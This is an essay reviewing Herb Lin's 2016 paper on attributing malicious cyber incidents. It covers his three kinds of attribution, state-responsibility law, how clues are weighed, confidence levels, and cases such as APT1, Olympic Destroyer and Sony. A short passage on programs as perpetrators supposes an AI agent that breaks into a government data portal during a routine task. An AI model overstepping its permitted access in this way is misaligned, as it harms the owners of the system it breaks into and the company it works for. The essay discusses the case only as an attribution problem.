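# Herb Lin's "Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents: From Soup to Nuts" (2016)

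## The paper and its three meanings of attribution

In computer security, attribution is the process of determining who or what is responsible for a malicious cyber incident, whether the incident wrecks a system or quietly copies files out of it. System administrators, police forces, intelligence agencies and security companies all engage in it, and they often mean different things by the word. Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), set out to sort those meanings and to follow the process from the first odd behaviour of a computer to a government's decision about what to do. (The subtitle, *From Soup to Nuts*, is an American phrase for a dinner from its first course to its last.)

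Lin moved into policy after a doctorate in physics at MIT. He worked on defence and arms control for the House Armed Services Committee from 1986 to 1990, directed studies of information technology at the National Research Council until 2014, and by 2016 held posts at Stanford's Hoover Institution and its Center for International Security and Cooperation. In the paper he aimed mostly to synthesise. He thought good work already existed on the technical, legal and political sides of attribution, but readers usually had to fit the pieces together themselves. He credits David Clark and Susan Landau with much of the threefold division at the centre of the paper, and Jason Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, with the scheme for grading a state's involvement.

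The paper exists in more than one version. Lin announced a prepublication text on Lawfare, a website on national security law, on 12 September 2016, and posted the introduction to the finished paper there eight days later. Hoover issued the paper as Aegis Series Paper No. 1607, dated 26 September in its preferred citation. A revised text followed in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs* 70(1), the "Cyber Issue" of Winter 2016, which the journal put online in March 2017. Most of the argument is the same in the Hoover and journal versions, but the journal version revises the definitions, and some of those changes matter below.

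### From malfunction to intrusion

In Lin's working definition, a cyber incident happens when a system that relies on information technology behaves as it should not. For example, a printer prints gibberish, a cash machine ejects hundreds of twenty-dollar bills onto the street, or a computer-controlled missile misses its target. Any of these can happen without anyone intending harm. The missile's operator may have aimed at a shadow, and a driver whose car failed to slow may have pressed the wrong pedal, in which case the machine did what its input called for. A programmer may also have left a flaw in the code by accident.

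Lin calls an incident an intrusion once investigators determine that it was malicious, meaning that someone caused it with intent to harm. The question of attribution usually arises only then. The term "intrusion" covers both attacks, which damage or disrupt, and what the literature calls exploitations, which steal information. Investigators can conclude that an incident was malicious without knowing the culprit, because some misbehaviour is so unlikely to be accidental that they presume malice. But a hijacked computer can send spam for an intruder while working perfectly for its owner, and nobody will investigate without a clue or a routine inspection.

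Lin illustrates this early stage with an office example. Bill, who works in human resources at a defence contractor, finds that a spreadsheet of employees' salaries has vanished from his hard drive. Network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it the evening before. Susan says she did nothing. She may be lying or forgetful, or someone may have tricked her into deleting the file or posed as her. Investigators must settle whether the deletion was deliberate and, if it was, whether the person who appears responsible really is. Lin treats whether Susan was careless about security as a separate question from who initiated the deletion.

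### Tony, Karen and George

The main scenario is more complicated, and Lin tells it from what he calls a God's-eye perspective, as it actually happened. An unauthorised party remotely takes control of a Defense Department computer in San Francisco, which Tony administers. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and unaware of it. The intruder is George, who sat at a computer in Greece and used it to get into Karen's. He is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian organised crime group. Its head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). Two weeks before the intrusion, Ivan and Sergey had dinner. They did not discuss computers or hacking, but Ivan mentioned that some activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble.

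Who is responsible? Lin's answer is that the question has three answers, and that they do not exclude one another.

Investigators can attribute the intrusion to one or more machines. Karen's computer is the easiest to find, because it connected directly to Tony's. Investigators look up its internet address, learn which service provider holds that address, and subpoena the provider for the subscriber's name. The provider may not have it, because some keep their logs only briefly and some share one address among many customers. If the provider supplies the name, investigators can get a warrant, examine Karen's machine and perhaps find malicious software that periodically contacts an address in Greece, the next link in the chain. Each link may require new legal permission and new technical work, particularly if it is abroad. The trail ends at the originating computer or where investigators can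 find no further traces.

One can also attribute the intrusion to a perpetrator, the person whose actions started it, in this case George. Finding the Greek computer does not prove that George used it, since someone else could have sat at it or logged in with his stolen credentials. Lin compares this to a pedestrian being killed by John Doe's car, since Doe's ownership of the car does not prove that he was driving. Even a trace unique to one person, such as typing rhythm, identifies that person only if investigators already have a record to match it against. Without one, they can learn at most that the same unknown person carried out two intrusions.

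Finally, attribution to an adversary means naming the party ultimately responsible, on whose behalf George acted. This may be George himself, but more often it is an employer, a gang or a government. Lin borrows here from Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012), which contrasts "who did it?" with "who is to blame?" and argues that blame can matter more to national security policymakers.

Each of these answers may supply clues to the others. A machine in a country where few people have access to computers narrows the list of suspects, for instance. But none of them entails the next, and they need not arrive in order. Lin's real case makes this clearer than his invented one. In 2013 the security company Mandiant reported on a group of hackers it called APT1. It had built up profiles of several individuals and was confident in those online personas, but much less sure of the real names behind them.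 It nonetheless had high confidence in tying the group to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army. Mandiant, in other words, knew the adversary better than it knew the perpetrators. (How it weighed the evidence belongs to the next section.)

The type of attribution a decision-maker should look for depends on their goal. This is probably the paper's most useful idea for a reader who has to act on it.

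| Goal | Attribute to | In the scenario | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | A machine | Karen's computer | Tony, who runs the target |
| Prosecute | A perpetrator | George | Someone above Tony |
| Deter later intrusions | An adversary | Disputed: the gang, Russia, China or Greece | Officials higher still |

While files are disappearing from his system, Tony needs to cut off a computer in Arkansas, and Karen's innocence doesn't matter for that purpose. A prosecutor needs to identify George, because criminal charges are brought against persons. A government that hopes to prevent the next intrusion gains little from identifying George, since an adversary can always find another skilled person to carry it out.

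The match is a little looser than it looks in a table. If Sergey ordered the intrusion, a prosecutor would want to charge him too, so the search for a defendant would overlap with the search for an adversary. Lin himself loosened the middle category in the journal version, where a perpetrator may be an organisation as well as a person. His example is a company that hacks for hire, either openly in a country that permits the business or underground in one that ignores it. The change is sensible, because a client who hires such a company may never learn which employee did the work, and the victim may have little reason to care. It also makes clear that "perpetrator" means whoever carried out the intrusion, whether or not they were at the keyboard, as opposed to whoever wanted it done.

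### Why blame is a legal and political question

Lin gives the reader a God's-eye view of the scenario, but the reader still cannot say who the adversary is. Lin says one could make a plausible case for Greece, because George worked from there; China, because he is a citizen; the crime group, because he is a member; or Russia, because of Ivan. Part of the difficulty is that Lin never says whether Sergey passed Ivan's complaint on to George. Even if Sergey did, more facts about the dinner would not settle whether a remark made there is enough to make Russia responsible.

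Lin contrasts George's case with an easy one, in which a warship from the imaginary country of Elbonia damages a US Navy ship with a missile in peacetime. The United States holds Elbonia responsible. If the Elbonian government replies that the captain acted on his own, it has to show this, for example by prosecuting him, opening the ship's message traffic to American investigators, or letting them interview the crew. The burden falls on Elbonia because, by settled convention, states answer for their armed forces. Lin traces the convention to the long period when only states could build and use weapons capable of threatening national security. Warships also carry national markings, partly so that states can be held responsible for them. Neither circumstance applies to George, who needed only a computer and wore no insignia.

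Lin replaces the convention with a scale of state involvement that closely follows Healey's taxonomy. At the lowest level, a state prohibits hacking but cannot enforce the ban. At the next, it tolerates hacking by declining to outlaw it or to prosecute hackers. At the third, it encourages hacking through covert help, through "suggestions", or by promoting a culture that applauds it. At the fourth, it directs hacking by asking or contracting outside groups to carry out particular operations. At the highest level, it conducts the hacking itself, with its own military or intelligence services. A state can be at different levels for different activities. For example, it might conduct espionage but forbid destructive attacks. In the journal version, Lin added a new lowest level for a state that cannot detect hacking within its borders at all, and credited the idea to David Aitel.

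If the ladder is applied to the scenario, which Lin does not do himself, Greece belongs on one of the two lowest rungs, unless Greek officials knew about George and did not stop him. Russia might belong on the "encourage" rung if Ivan meant his remark as a hint, but on none if he was only complaining about work. George's citizenship alone does not put China on the ladder, since Lin knew of no body of international law that makes a state responsible for people's actions just because they are its citizens.

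Lin and Healey disagree about what the ladder is for. Healey thought that investigators suffered from "attribution fixation", a refusal to assess who was behind an attack until forensics had identified the attacking machines. He wanted policymakers to start from the top and hold nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or their citizens. Lin declines to say how high on the ladder a state must be to count as responsible. He thinks that no amount of forensic information will settle the question, and that in practice a government will choose its definition to suit the facts of each case. A consensus on some minimum rung may develop, but "we are not there yet." He also allows that several states might share the blame. Because of his caution, the ladder accurately describes what governments argue about but gives them no way to resolve it.

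The two versions also give different reasons for setting the adversary apart. The Hoover text says that naming an ultimately responsible party raises legal, policy and political issues much more than naming a machine or a person does. In the journal, Lin adds that identifying machines and perpetrators involves behaviour, whereas identifying an adversary involves motive and intent, which are harder to ascertain. That is true, but it is a weaker reason, because intent is still a fact that a well-placed spy could report. Even if every fact were known, someone would still have to decide how far up the chain of responsibility to place the adversary. Lin's own scenario supports the Hoover text's reason.

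International law supplies part of a standard, and quite a strict one for some rungs. As Finlay and Payne point out in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks*, a state is legally responsible for an unlawful act only if the act is attributable to it. The usual guide is a set of draft articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Lin discusses them in the text of the journal version but mentions them only in notes to the Hoover paper. Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ as the state's own, which covers the Elbonian captain and the top rung of the ladder. Article 8 extends this to private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, which roughly covers the "direct" rung.

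Two international courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over an armed group for the group's acts to be attributed to the state. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control". The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to it because nobody had shown that it controlled the particular operations in which they committed them. In the *Tadić* case (1999), the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found this test too demanding and held that "overall control" is enough for an organised armed group. Under that test, the state must help to organise or plan the group's military activity in general, beyond paying and arming it, but need not order each act. The International Court of Justice kept to its own test in its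 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica.

On the facts Lin gives, neither test would make Russia legally responsible. Ivan gave no instructions, so the FSB did not control this operation, and nothing suggests that it plans the gang's work in general. A US president might well blame Moscow anyway, and might be right to do so as a matter of politics. A state with less involvement could still be legally responsible on other grounds. The commentary that Lin quotes in the journal version allows that a state may be responsible for the effects of private conduct if it "failed to take necessary measures to prevent those effects." The state's wrong is then its failure to act, and the hacking itself is not attributed to it. Lin also recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States treated harbouring terrorists as enough to make a state responsible,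 and that the UN Security Council and many governments accepted this. He finds this suggestive for cyber intrusions but does not claim that it applies to them.

Ten years later, governments still use the general rules, and no separate rule has emerged for attributing cyber operations to states. The draft articles have not become a treaty, though states and courts treat much of their content as customary law. In July 2025, a UN working group open to all member states finished five years of talks with a consensus report that set up a permanent forum for further discussion. The group reaffirmed that international law applies to states' use of information technology, but did not change the control tests. The lower rungs remain the most contested. UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm that a state should not knowingly allow others to use its territory for wrongful cyber acts, but they disagree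 about whether states also have a binding duty to this effect. The word "knowingly" matters because it would seem to excuse a state on Aitel's rung, which is unable to see such acts.

### When the perpetrator is a program

While discussing how hard it is to tie activity to a person, Lin remarks in passing that the perpetrator of an intrusion "could even have been a computer program" that somebody had set to run autonomously. The spread of AI agents has since made this a fair test of his scheme. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group had used its Claude model to carry out most of the work of an espionage campaign, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Lin's three meanings cover this case well enough. The people who chose the targets and started the model set the intrusion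 in motion, so they are the perpetrators, and the state behind them is the alleged adversary. The scheme would fit an accident badly. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a routine task, and the agent breaks into a government data portal while doing it. If nobody meant the agent to do this, there is no foul play in Lin's sense, and the breach counts as a malfunction that looks like an intrusion. Machine attribution is still useful, since someone has to stop the agent. But a search for an adversary's hostile intent may find none, leaving only a question about how much care the company took, much like the one Lin put aside in Susan's case. Lin partly foresaw this difficulty. In a note he observed that as systems grow more sophisticated, it becomes harder to tell human error from computer error, and a malicious actor from "some unanticipated quirk". He wrote that he had considerable sympathy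 with the point but left it out because people did not usually count it as part of attribution.

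## How clues become a judgment with a confidence level

Many engineers and lawyers have believed that the way the internet works makes it impossible to attribute an intrusion reliably. The internet carries data in small packets, each with a field for the sender's address. A skilled user can write a false address there, which is very simple if the sender needs no reply. Intruders also route their traffic through hijacked machines, as George did with Karen's. Michael Caloyannides, a specialist in computer forensics, argued in 2009 that forensics cannot show who put data where an investigator found it, and so "it can be evidence of nothing."

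Lin agrees that the internet's design limits technical forensics, the search for traces on computers and networks, but he does not accept the conclusion drawn from this. Forensics is the main source of evidence only when the goal is to find a machine. Malicious software also spread on floppy disks and dial-up bulletin boards before the internet existed, and analysts had much the same trouble tracing who wrote it. To identify a person or a government, an investigator can use all-source analysis, which combines technical traces with reports from spies, intercepted messages, and knowledge of history and politics. Even an intruder who knows every trick for hiding traces may forget to use one.

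American officials moved towards this view over several years, but not steadily. In 2010 William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, said that a missile has a return address but a computer virus generally does not, and that identifying an attacker might take months, if it was possible at all. Two years later Leon Panetta, by then secretary of defense, announced "significant advances" and warned potential aggressors that the United States could locate them. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, testified in 2015 that most intruders could no longer assume they would stay hidden. In 2016 he was more guarded, and expected better tradecraft, proxies and cover organisations to hinder quick, high-confidence attribution. His office took a middle position in a background paper to its assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, calling attribution "difficult but not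 impossible" (ODNI, 2017).

These statements are imperfect evidence of what the agencies could do, since Panetta wanted to deter attackers and so had reason to sound sure. Lin still thinks the improvement was real. Governments had spent more on attribution and had a decade of past intrusions to compare with new ones. But intruders had also learned, and he expected more of them to plant false clues.

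Lin draws partly on Rid and Buchanan (2014). Their *Attributing Cyber Attacks* treats attribution as a way of reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than a puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. At the tactical level, analysts ask how the intrusion worked; at the operational level, what the attack's overall design and the attacker's profile look like; and at the strategic level, who is responsible and why. Work can start on any level, as when a political crisis leads officials to expect an intrusion before any computer shows signs of one. The levels describe the work analysts do to identify a machine, perpetrator or adversary, and identifying any one of these may need work on every level. Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as analysts move from technical questions to political ones, because motives leave no direct technical evidence.

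### What each source can show

Forensics on the victim's systems can yield internet addresses, malicious code and details such as a keyboard's language setting. A honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract intruders and covertly observe them, records how an intruder behaves so that its owner can recognise the same behaviour later. Neither method supplies a name. Implants that a government has already placed in an adversary's networks can reveal more, because they may capture the traffic as an intrusion begins, or officials' messages about it. According to press reports that Lin cites, such implants helped American agencies tie the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. But a government must choose in advance whom to watch, so it will tend to have its best evidence about the countries it already suspects.

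If an intrusion uses the same code or addresses as an earlier one, the same party may be behind both. Investigators who have already identified that party can attribute the new intrusion to it, but any error in the first attribution will carry over. Intruders also make mistakes. In one of Lin's invented examples, an investigator finds the text "Linsong9862" inside the program used against Tony's computer, which is also the user name on the dating profile of a Chinese computer scientist who says he lives in Greece. In another, American intelligence has infiltrated a Chinese hackers' forum, where George asked about the San Francisco facility's security eight days before the intrusion.

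The skill an intrusion required can narrow the list of suspects. Analysts attributed Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, to states partly because it targeted particular configurations of Siemens controllers and hid the damage from the operators. It also used up several previously unknown software flaws, which attackers normally save. But Lin cites Clement Guitton and Elaine Korzak's caution that people use "sophistication" too loosely for it to be a reliable sign of a state's involvement.

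Human sources can sometimes provide evidence that isn't on any computer. A spy in a foreign leader's office might report that the leadership ordered the intrusion, and Lin thinks such a report could be conclusive when combined with forensics. Motive and history are much weaker evidence, because several governments would like access to an American defence computer, and anyone who plants evidence will presumably pick a scapegoat with a plausible motive.

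### From Shanghai addresses to an army unit

Mandiant's 2013 report on APT1, a group that had spied on a wide range of victims since 2006, shows how a company combined such clues. Much of the intrusion traffic came from blocks of addresses belonging to Chinese internet providers in Shanghai. The hackers managed their access with a Microsoft remote desktop program, and in most cases had set the keyboard to simplified Chinese. To identify the people involved, Mandiant looked at who had registered the web domains the group used. The registration details could be false, but the registrants repeated the same errors, and their email addresses appeared on other sites where they had described themselves. Mandiant used this information to piece together the hackers' online personas.

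Mandiant's last step was to compare APT1 with Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. APT1 had stolen from industries that China considered strategic to its growth. The unit's mission and resources matched APT1's, and it was in the same part of Shanghai. It recruited from science and engineering departments and trained English speakers in subjects such as covert communications and network security. Mandiant also found a memo about special fibre-optic lines that the state company China Telecom had provided to the unit in the name of national defence.

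Mandiant acknowledged that some other secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers, with direct access to Shanghai's telecommunications, might have run the same campaign "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". The company evidently meant this to sound absurd, and it does, but it helps show which clues point to the unit itself. Any group of hackers in Shanghai would have left Shanghai addresses and Chinese keyboard settings, so those clues cannot distinguish the army from other hackers there. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, makes the same point about Moscow working hours, a Russian address and a Cyrillic keyboard, which would fit any Russian hacker or an impostor. The case against the unit therefore rests on the match in mission, the scale of the operation and the location. Those clues are good, but they would fit contractors working for the unit about as well as its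 own officers.

### When weak clues add up

Lin's most important argument about evidence, made in a box and an endnote, is that clues should be judged together. In the note he says he used to share the engineers' view. He would examine each piece of evidence, find it less than conclusive and discard it, until he had nothing left and concluded that attribution was impossible. If several radars detect a target in the same place at the same moment, each detection may be doubtful, but it is very unlikely that all of them are wrong.

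This works only if the radars fail independently. An intruder who wants to mislead investigators will plant various false clues, which will agree with each other because one person planted them. Lin concludes that an investigator must allow for the chance that a new clue is not independent of the others, but should discard it only if that chance is 100%. The higher the chance, the more the investigator needs corroboration from outside the computers.

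An invented example, not Lin's, shows how much the confidence level depends on whether the clues are independent. Suppose investigators start with a 10% suspicion of some group, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then find four clues, each with a probability of 0.6 if the group is guilty and 0.2 if it is not. Each independent clue triples the odds, so four of them raise the odds to 9 to 1, a suspicion of 90%. If all four clues have a common origin, they count as one clue, which triples the odds only once and raises the suspicion to 25%.

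Now suppose the investigators think there is an even chance that the four clues have a common origin, whether or not the group is guilty. The probability of seeing all four clues is then ½ × 0.6⁴ + ½ × 0.6, or about 0.365, if the group is guilty, and ½ × 0.2⁴ + ½ × 0.2, or about 0.101, if it is not. The ratio is 3.6, compared with 3 for a single clue, so the suspicion rises to about 29%, which is much closer to 25% than to 90%.

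| Chance of a common origin | Suspicion after four clues |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 100% | 25% |

The result is so low because four independent clues would almost never all point to an innocent group, while a single source behind all four would make them do so a fifth of the time. The clues' agreement is therefore evidence that they share a source, and in the even-chance case it raises the probability that they do from 50% to 94%. Lin is right that investigators should keep the extra clues, but here the last three together add only four percentage points to the suspicion. One more clue of the same strength, from a source that is certainly independent, would raise it from 29% to 55%, so investigators have good reason to look for a human source before searching the same hard disk again.

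Lin's endnote conflates two problems that the example separates. Clues may share an innocent origin, such as a single borrowed tool, in which case they still count as one clue. If somebody planted them to frame the group, they may count for nothing, or even be evidence that the group was not responsible.

### Copied code, a forged header and a sunken ship

Attribution methods are hard to test because investigators almost never learn for certain who was behind an intrusion. A hacking contest at the 2013 DEF CON convention was an exception. Twenty teams defended their own servers while attacking everyone else's, and the organisers recorded the traffic. Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues extracted about 10 million attacks from the recordings for *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (2015). For each target, they trained classifiers on the first 90% of the attacks and used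 them to predict which of the 19 other teams had launched the rest. Their best method was right 37% of the time on average, against 5.3% for random guessing. Attacks that they labelled deceptive accounted for most of the errors.

Lin cites this result as evidence that deception caused most of the misidentifications, but the result doesn't establish that. The researchers called an attack deceptive whenever several teams used the same attack code on the same target. A team that captured a rival's code and reused it may not have cared whom the victim blamed. These copies also made up almost 90% of all the attacks, so they would have produced most of the errors even if they had been no harder to attribute than the rest.

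The study better supports his advice against throwing clues away. When Nunes and colleagues removed the copies from the training data, keeping only attacks by the first team to use each piece of code, accuracy fell to 34%. When they kept attacks by the three teams that had used it most, accuracy rose to 42%. In *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016), a follow-up on the same contest, Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues first shortened the list of suspects with logical rules, using facts such as who had used the code first or most often. That raised accuracy from 37% to 62%. Motive and human sources might shorten the list similarly in a real investigation, though the contest could not test that.

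The 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea provided a real example of a false flag, which is evidence planted to make investigators blame someone else. Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* describes how malware later named Olympic Destroyer shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline just before the opening ceremony. Analysts soon noticed that its code resembled that of several groups. In *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*, published on 14 February 2018, Recorded Future's analysts suspected that someone had mixed the resemblances on purpose.

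The security company Kaspersky then found what looked like a decisive clue. Microsoft's programming tools leave a record, called a Rich header, of how they built a file. Security Affairs reported that the header in the malware's file-wiping component completely matched known files from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, and nothing else in Kaspersky's collection. Its researchers provisionally blamed Lazarus. But the motive made little sense, and what they saw on a visit to a compromised site in South Korea did not fit the group's habits. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, these doubts led them to recheck the header by hand against the code it was supposed to describe. The two did not match, because somebody had copied the header from an older Lazarus file.

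This supports Lin's case for looking beyond forensics, although researchers needed more forensics to settle the matter. It also shows that one seemingly strong clue can mislead investigators, just as many weak ones can. The header looked like very strong evidence, but only on the assumption that nobody had thought to forge it. Once the researchers had exposed the forgery, the header counted against the theory that Lazarus was responsible, since the group had little reason to fake its own signature, but it did not identify the forger. The British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, in a statement listed in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case file from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia.

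It is hard to say how often states carry out false flag cyberattacks. In SC Magazine's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*, Kevin Mandia, Mandiant's chief executive, suggested that they mostly hold back because they do not want everyone else doing it too. States that do try may not expect to fool an intelligence service that has its own sources. The Cipher Brief describes the aim as undermining public confidence in attribution, and a few days of confusion may be enough to do that.

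Lin uses the sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, a case outside computing, as a model of all-source analysis. The ship sank on 26 March 2010, and 46 sailors died. Investigators from South Korea and four Western countries recovered parts of a torpedo from the site. The parts matched drawings that North Korea had given to foreign buyers, and a Korean marking on them was consistent with one on a North Korean torpedo found earlier. A few small North Korean submarines had left port two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after it, while submarines from other neighbouring countries were at or near their bases. The investigators concluded that a North Korean submarine had fired the torpedo.

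Lin does not mention that this conclusion was controversial. North Korea denied it. Russia sent its own experts, who reportedly doubted it, and the physicist Seung-Hun Lee and the political scientist J. J. Suh argued that the residue on the torpedo parts had not come from an explosion. In July 2010 the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming the attacker. None of this proves the investigators wrong, and many governments accepted their finding. But the clues were less independent of one another than the radars were. The drawings and the marking both concern the recovered torpedo, so anyone who doubts that it sank the ship can dismiss both. The submarine movements are separate evidence, but they show only that North Korea had the opportunity.

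### Confidence and likelihood

Intelligence analysts attach a confidence level to their attribution judgments. Lin takes his definitions of these levels from a 2007 US intelligence estimate of Iran's nuclear programme. High confidence generally means that analysts have high-quality information, or that the nature of the question allows a solid judgment, though the judgment may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating. Low confidence means the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that analysts have serious concerns about their sources.

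All of these definitions concern the basis for a judgment, which is separate from the probability that the judgment is true. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, already made this distinction for US intelligence agencies before Lin wrote. Its scale of likelihood defines "unlikely" as 20–45%, "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

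By that standard, Lin blurs confidence and probability. He calls the confidence levels "words of estimative probability", a phrase from a 1964 essay by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent. That essay dealt with words such as "probable" and did not discuss confidence. In the radar example, Lin treats a low-confidence detection as one with a low probability of being right. The Iran estimate he quotes also mixes the two, stating "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material.

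US intelligence agencies were also still confused after the 2015 directive, according to a study released by the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff. The study, based on information up to April 2019, found that the agencies agreed on three levels of confidence but not on the criteria for them. It calls likelihood and confidence "separate but not separable". An analyst can reasonably say that one country will probably invade another and have moderate confidence in that judgment, but it makes no sense to say that an invasion is almost certain and then admit to low confidence.

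The distinction matters for attribution because clues may not be independent. In the invented example above, 90% would be "very likely" on the official scale, but that figure assumes the four clues are independent. If nobody has checked whether they share an origin, it deserves little confidence. After Olympic Destroyer, it makes sense to build this check into the definition of confidence. Sophos, a security company, does so by requiring analysts to find a low potential for deception before they claim high confidence.

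Governments seldom report their uncertainty this carefully when they go public. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a 2023 study from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found only a few official attributions that gave a confidence level or a likelihood. SC Magazine reported that Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, called White House attributions "100 percent". Lin thought it very hard to be 100% confident of any attribution, and the directive's scale stops at 99%.

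Nobody outside governments can say how often attributions are right, and developments since 2025 have improved the methods of attribution more than the measurement of its accuracy. In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike announced that they had matched their separate names for more than 80 hacking groups. That makes their reports easier to compare, but two companies can agree on which intrusions belong together and both be wrong about who sponsors them. Their agreement is also weaker evidence if they worked from the same samples or read each other's reports. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, which describes how one vendor scores its evidence, lists adopting "whatever name another vendor already uses" as a temptation for analysts.

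## What proof a government needs when it accuses in public

American law sets how strong the evidence must be before a judge or jury may hold someone responsible. Lin lists six of these standards, from least to most strict, and points out that none of them binds a government when it blames another country for an intrusion.

| Standard | Roughly what it takes | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that suggest wrongdoing | Police stop someone briefly |
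| Probable cause | A fair probability | Arrest, search warrant, indictment |
| Substantial evidence | Enough for a reasonable person to accept the finding | A court reviews an agency's decision |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Most civil suits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Substantially more likely than not | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Near certainty | Criminal conviction |

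Lin concludes that the test for a government is whether its decision is reasonable, given everything it knows. He argues that national security decisions lack the features of a trial, where judges and jurors are supposed to be impartial and the accused has rights. A judge can exclude evidence that the police obtained improperly, for example, but national security officials may use information however their agencies obtained it. These officials are also biased, because their job is to protect their own country's interests, and no world government exists to judge between them and the accused state. They must often act when their analysts have only low or moderate confidence.

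This was close to official American doctrine. In November 2016 Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said that international law sets no explicit standard of proof for attribution and generally requires states to act reasonably under the circumstances. *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), by the law professor Kristen Eichensehr, also quotes a British version, in which the victim must be "confident" of its attribution before it responds. Both tests are weak because the accuser judges whether it has met them, using evidence that nobody else can see.

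American intelligence agencies have since made Lin's contrast less clear by using the courts' terms. Eichensehr points out that a 2018 official guide to attribution defines high confidence as evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative" and moderate confidence as "clear and convincing" evidence. No judge checks whether analysts mean the same thing by these terms as courts do.

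### What international courts have asked for

International courts offer less guidance than American ones. Lin relies on Nicholas Tsagourias, a scholar of international law, who found no specific standard of evidence for claims of self-defence. Lin credits him with suggesting that charges of exceptional gravity need "fully conclusive" evidence, a threshold somewhere between the civil and criminal standards. Eichensehr shows that the phrase actually comes from the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica genocide. The court requires more certainty for graver charges but has never set out a scale. The standard is unclear for wrongs less serious than an armed attack, which include the great majority of intrusions.

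Two older judgments deal with cases where the accused controls the evidence. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the court complained that secrecy made it hard to establish the facts, let alone who was responsible for them. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), mines had damaged British warships in Albanian waters. Britain could not freely gather evidence on Albanian territory, so the court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The court found that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible without deciding who had laid them.

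*Corfu Channel*, which Lin cites, only partly supports his claim that even an international court may demand less proof than a domestic one. The court relaxed its rules about the kind of evidence Britain could use, but in the same passage it required that inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt". The ruling supports Lin's view that circumstantial clues can be enough when they fit together, but it does not lower the certainty required.

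### The Sony dispute

In November 2014 intruders stole confidential files from Sony Pictures, published many of them and wiped the company's computers. Sony was about to release a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI announced that North Korea was responsible. It said that the malware resembled earlier North Korean malware, that IP addresses written into the code had communicated with known North Korean ones, and that the tools resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media outlets. It withheld other evidence to protect its sources.

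Many security specialists were unconvinced. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2015), in *Attack Attribution in Cyberspace*, objected that the attackers had not mentioned the film until the press did. He thought the culprits were more likely hackers who had long disliked Sony, or possibly a disgruntled insider. The security company Norse told the FBI that it suspected six people, including at least one former Sony employee. Marc Rogers, a security researcher, wrote that the evidence for such an accusation should be "both admissible and effective in a court of law."

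Lin replies that this is the wrong test, for the reasons above. He also notes that an insider's involvement would not clear North Korea, because its agents might have recruited the insider. In his terms, the insider could be a perpetrator and North Korea the adversary.

But the objection also holds outside a courtroom. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had worked in the Justice Department, put it better in *The Sony Hack* (2014), published on the day of the FBI's announcement. He pointed out that the published evidence showed only a resemblance to earlier attacks. The public could not check who was behind those attacks either, and anyone who knew their features could imitate them. The government may have had excellent intelligence from inside North Korea that justified its own confidence, but this gave the rest of the world no reason to believe the accusation. Goldsmith's point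 was that solving attribution "in the basement of Ft. Meade", the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), does not solve the problem of justifying a response in public.

Lin separates a government's task of satisfying itself about who was responsible from the often harder task of persuading others. It may need to persuade its own citizens, its allies and neutral states, and each may want different evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 (Lin misdates it to 1963), an American envoy offered to show Charles de Gaulle photographs of the Soviet missiles, and de Gaulle replied that the president's word was good enough. Lin doubts that even friendly governments would often say this now, after the false claims about Iraqi weapons and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. Some still come close. In February 2020 the Czech foreign ministry backed its allies'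 accusation that Russia had attacked Georgian computer systems, while admitting, as Eichensehr records, that it lacked the primary forensic evidence. Such trust between allies has lasted better than Lin expected, but it doesn't help a government persuade states that are not its allies.

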